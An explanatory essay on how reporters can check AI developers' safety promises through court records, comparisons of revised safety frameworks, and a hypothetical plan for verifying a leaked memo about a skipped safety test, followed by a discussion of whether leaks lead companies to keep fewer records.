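In an American lawsuit, each side can usually require the other to hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. Much of this material stays confidential, but some becomes public when lawyers file it with the court. In late 2025, for example, the court in Elon Musk's case against OpenAI released testimony in which Ilya Sutskever described a 52-page memo about Sam Altman that he had written for board members.

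A case against Meta came closer to testing a safety claim. In November 2025, American school districts alleged in court filings that the company had stopped a study, Project Mercury, after finding that people who left Facebook for a week felt less depressed and lonely. Meta said it stopped the study because the method was flawed. The filings concerned social media, but they show that a lawsuit can reveal internal research a company never published.

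Court files have some advantages over leaks. No employee has to risk a job to provide them, lawyers on both sides can dispute whether they are genuine, and American law generally protects newsrooms that report court records fairly and accurately. But lawyers choose the documents that help their client, and most cases settle before trial. A consortium could assign reporters to follow the cases against every developer and ask judges to unseal important files. Many newsrooms already make such requests, often together.

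### Checks that need no access

Outsiders can test some promises using only the developers' own publications. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks, looking for changes that the companies had not pointed out. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what a commitment covered, when it applied, who had to act, how binding it was, what the company would disclose or what would follow from a result.

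Zhu then checked whether a reader of the company's own account of the revision would learn of each change. The account might announce a change clearly, mention it only in part or leave it out. This gives two measures:

strict rate = (changes left out + changes partly announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = changes left out ÷ all material changes

Zhu found that companies failed to announce 64 per cent of material changes by the strict measure, which counts partly announced changes as failures, and 30 per cent by the lenient measure, which counts only changes left out entirely. Three-quarters of the changes Zhu traced weakened or removed a commitment. By the strict measure, companies failed to identify 70 per cent of the weakened commitments, compared with 52 per cent of the strengthened ones.

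The results could reflect carelessness as much as concealment. One weakness of the method is that an AI model from Anthropic's Claude family did the first round of coding, although Anthropic's own frameworks were among the documents. Zhu reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually and spot-checked 45 of the rest. AI models also did the repeat codings that tested reliability, and no other person coded the documents independently. Because the data are public, a consortium could have several reporters code a sample by hand.

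The study already helps reporters check whether a company kept its commitments, since they need the framework that applied on the relevant day. Zhu found nine cases in which a company had replaced a file with different text under the same web address or version label. Anthropic does better than most in one respect, because since version 2.2 it has published a marked-up copy showing every edit to its main framework. In the pair of versions Zhu tested, the markings showed all five material changes. Without the markings, a reader would have missed two of those changes or learned of them only in part.

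Checks like this can reveal that a promise has changed, but not whether the company kept it.

### How the checks could work together

The following hypothetical plan combines methods that reporters, evaluators and regulators have used separately. Nobody is known to have tried the whole plan.

Suppose Nora works for a large AI developer in California. She has a two-page internal memo stating that the company released a model without a biological weapons test that its safety framework required. About 60 colleagues also received the memo.

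**Authentication.** Nora gives the memo to one reporter, and only that reporter and one editor learn her name. If it came by email, the newsroom checks the signature itself. One partner newsroom asks former employees about the memo's format and the test, while another compares its dates and model version with the system card. The editor counts only the independent confirmations. The partners also find a saved copy of the framework from the release date. If that version said only that the company "may" run the test, skipping it broke no promise.

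Another team might have run the test, so the partners look for a second witness or a log before they report as fact that the company skipped it.

A technical panel of three specialists reads the memo: one in biological weapons risks, one who has run tests on AI models and one who studies safety frameworks. None has a confidentiality agreement with the developer, or has taken money from the developer or a rival in the past two years. These conditions would rule out some of the best-qualified evaluators. The panelists read a retyped version, without names or other details that could identify Nora, on an offline computer in the newsroom. They promise secrecy until publication and write down their answers separately before discussing them.

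The panel has to decide whether the missing test was the one the framework required, and whether any other published test covered the same danger. The newsrooms publish the panel's conclusions, including any disagreement, but the panel cannot veto the story.

Nora's lawyer, rather than the consortium, sends the full memo to the attorney general, because California law protects that kind of report. The lawyer sends it before the reporters contact the company, so that the attorney general can tell the company to preserve its logs. The partners have set their publication date by then. If the panel thinks the model could be dangerous now, the partners also warn the developer immediately.

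The consortium sends the company one list of questions and allows two weeks for a reply. It asks when the test took place and on which version. It also offers an easy way to refute the story. The company's new external auditor could inspect the log and state publicly whether the test happened, without revealing the questions or results.

The newsrooms publish the finding, the framework's exact wording, the panel's views and the company's response. They withhold the memo, the names of its recipients and the contents of the test. If they have no second source, they attribute the claim that the test was skipped to an internal memo.

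The story could still run if the attorney general did nothing or the auditor refused to help. If the company replied that a different test was just as good, readers would still learn that it had departed from its framework. But the dispute would shift from what the company did to whether its judgement was sound, and the specialists might disagree about that.

Other failures would do real harm. A log showing that the test took place could surface after publication, perhaps because the company refused to answer and kept the log for its defence. The company could also identify Nora. The memo's sixty recipients give her some cover, but less if only a few opened it that month. Her lawyer's report adds another risk, because the attorney general's questions to the company may reveal which document the office has seen.

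### Whether leaks make companies share less

Managers who fear leaks may keep fewer records, restrict who can read them and stop inviting outsiders. If so, a consortium could expose one false claim and make the next one harder to detect. Engineers might also miss a danger that another team had already found.

Some evidence supports this. In October 2021, soon after Frances Haugen's disclosures, Facebook restricted access to some internal discussion groups about platform safety. METR acknowledged that its report might discourage developers from calling in outside researchers after serious incidents, and that this concern affected drafting and redaction decisions. It stood by its findings, but the admission shows that an evaluator may soften a report to protect future access, which newsrooms have less reason to do.

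Lawsuits can also lead companies to get rid of records. In 2023 a federal judge found that Google had let employees' chats be deleted automatically, many after 24 hours, when it should have kept them as evidence in an antitrust case. This suggests that even if leaks stopped, a company worried about its records might still get rid of them.

Exposure can also lead a company to disclose more. OpenAI published its reporting framework soon after the wiki story, although it might have been planning one already. Zhu cites an index in which AI developers' transparency improved at first and then declined, but competition could explain the decline just as well as leaks.

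No known study has measured how leaks affect record-keeping at AI companies. Researchers could compare how much detail a developer's system cards contain before and after a major leak, and do the same for developers that had none. Counting the memos that staff decided not to write would be much harder. Technical records are probably safer, because engineers need test logs to improve their models. Emails in which staff object to a decision or explain why they made it are the most likely to disappear, and reporters often need those to show what a company knew.
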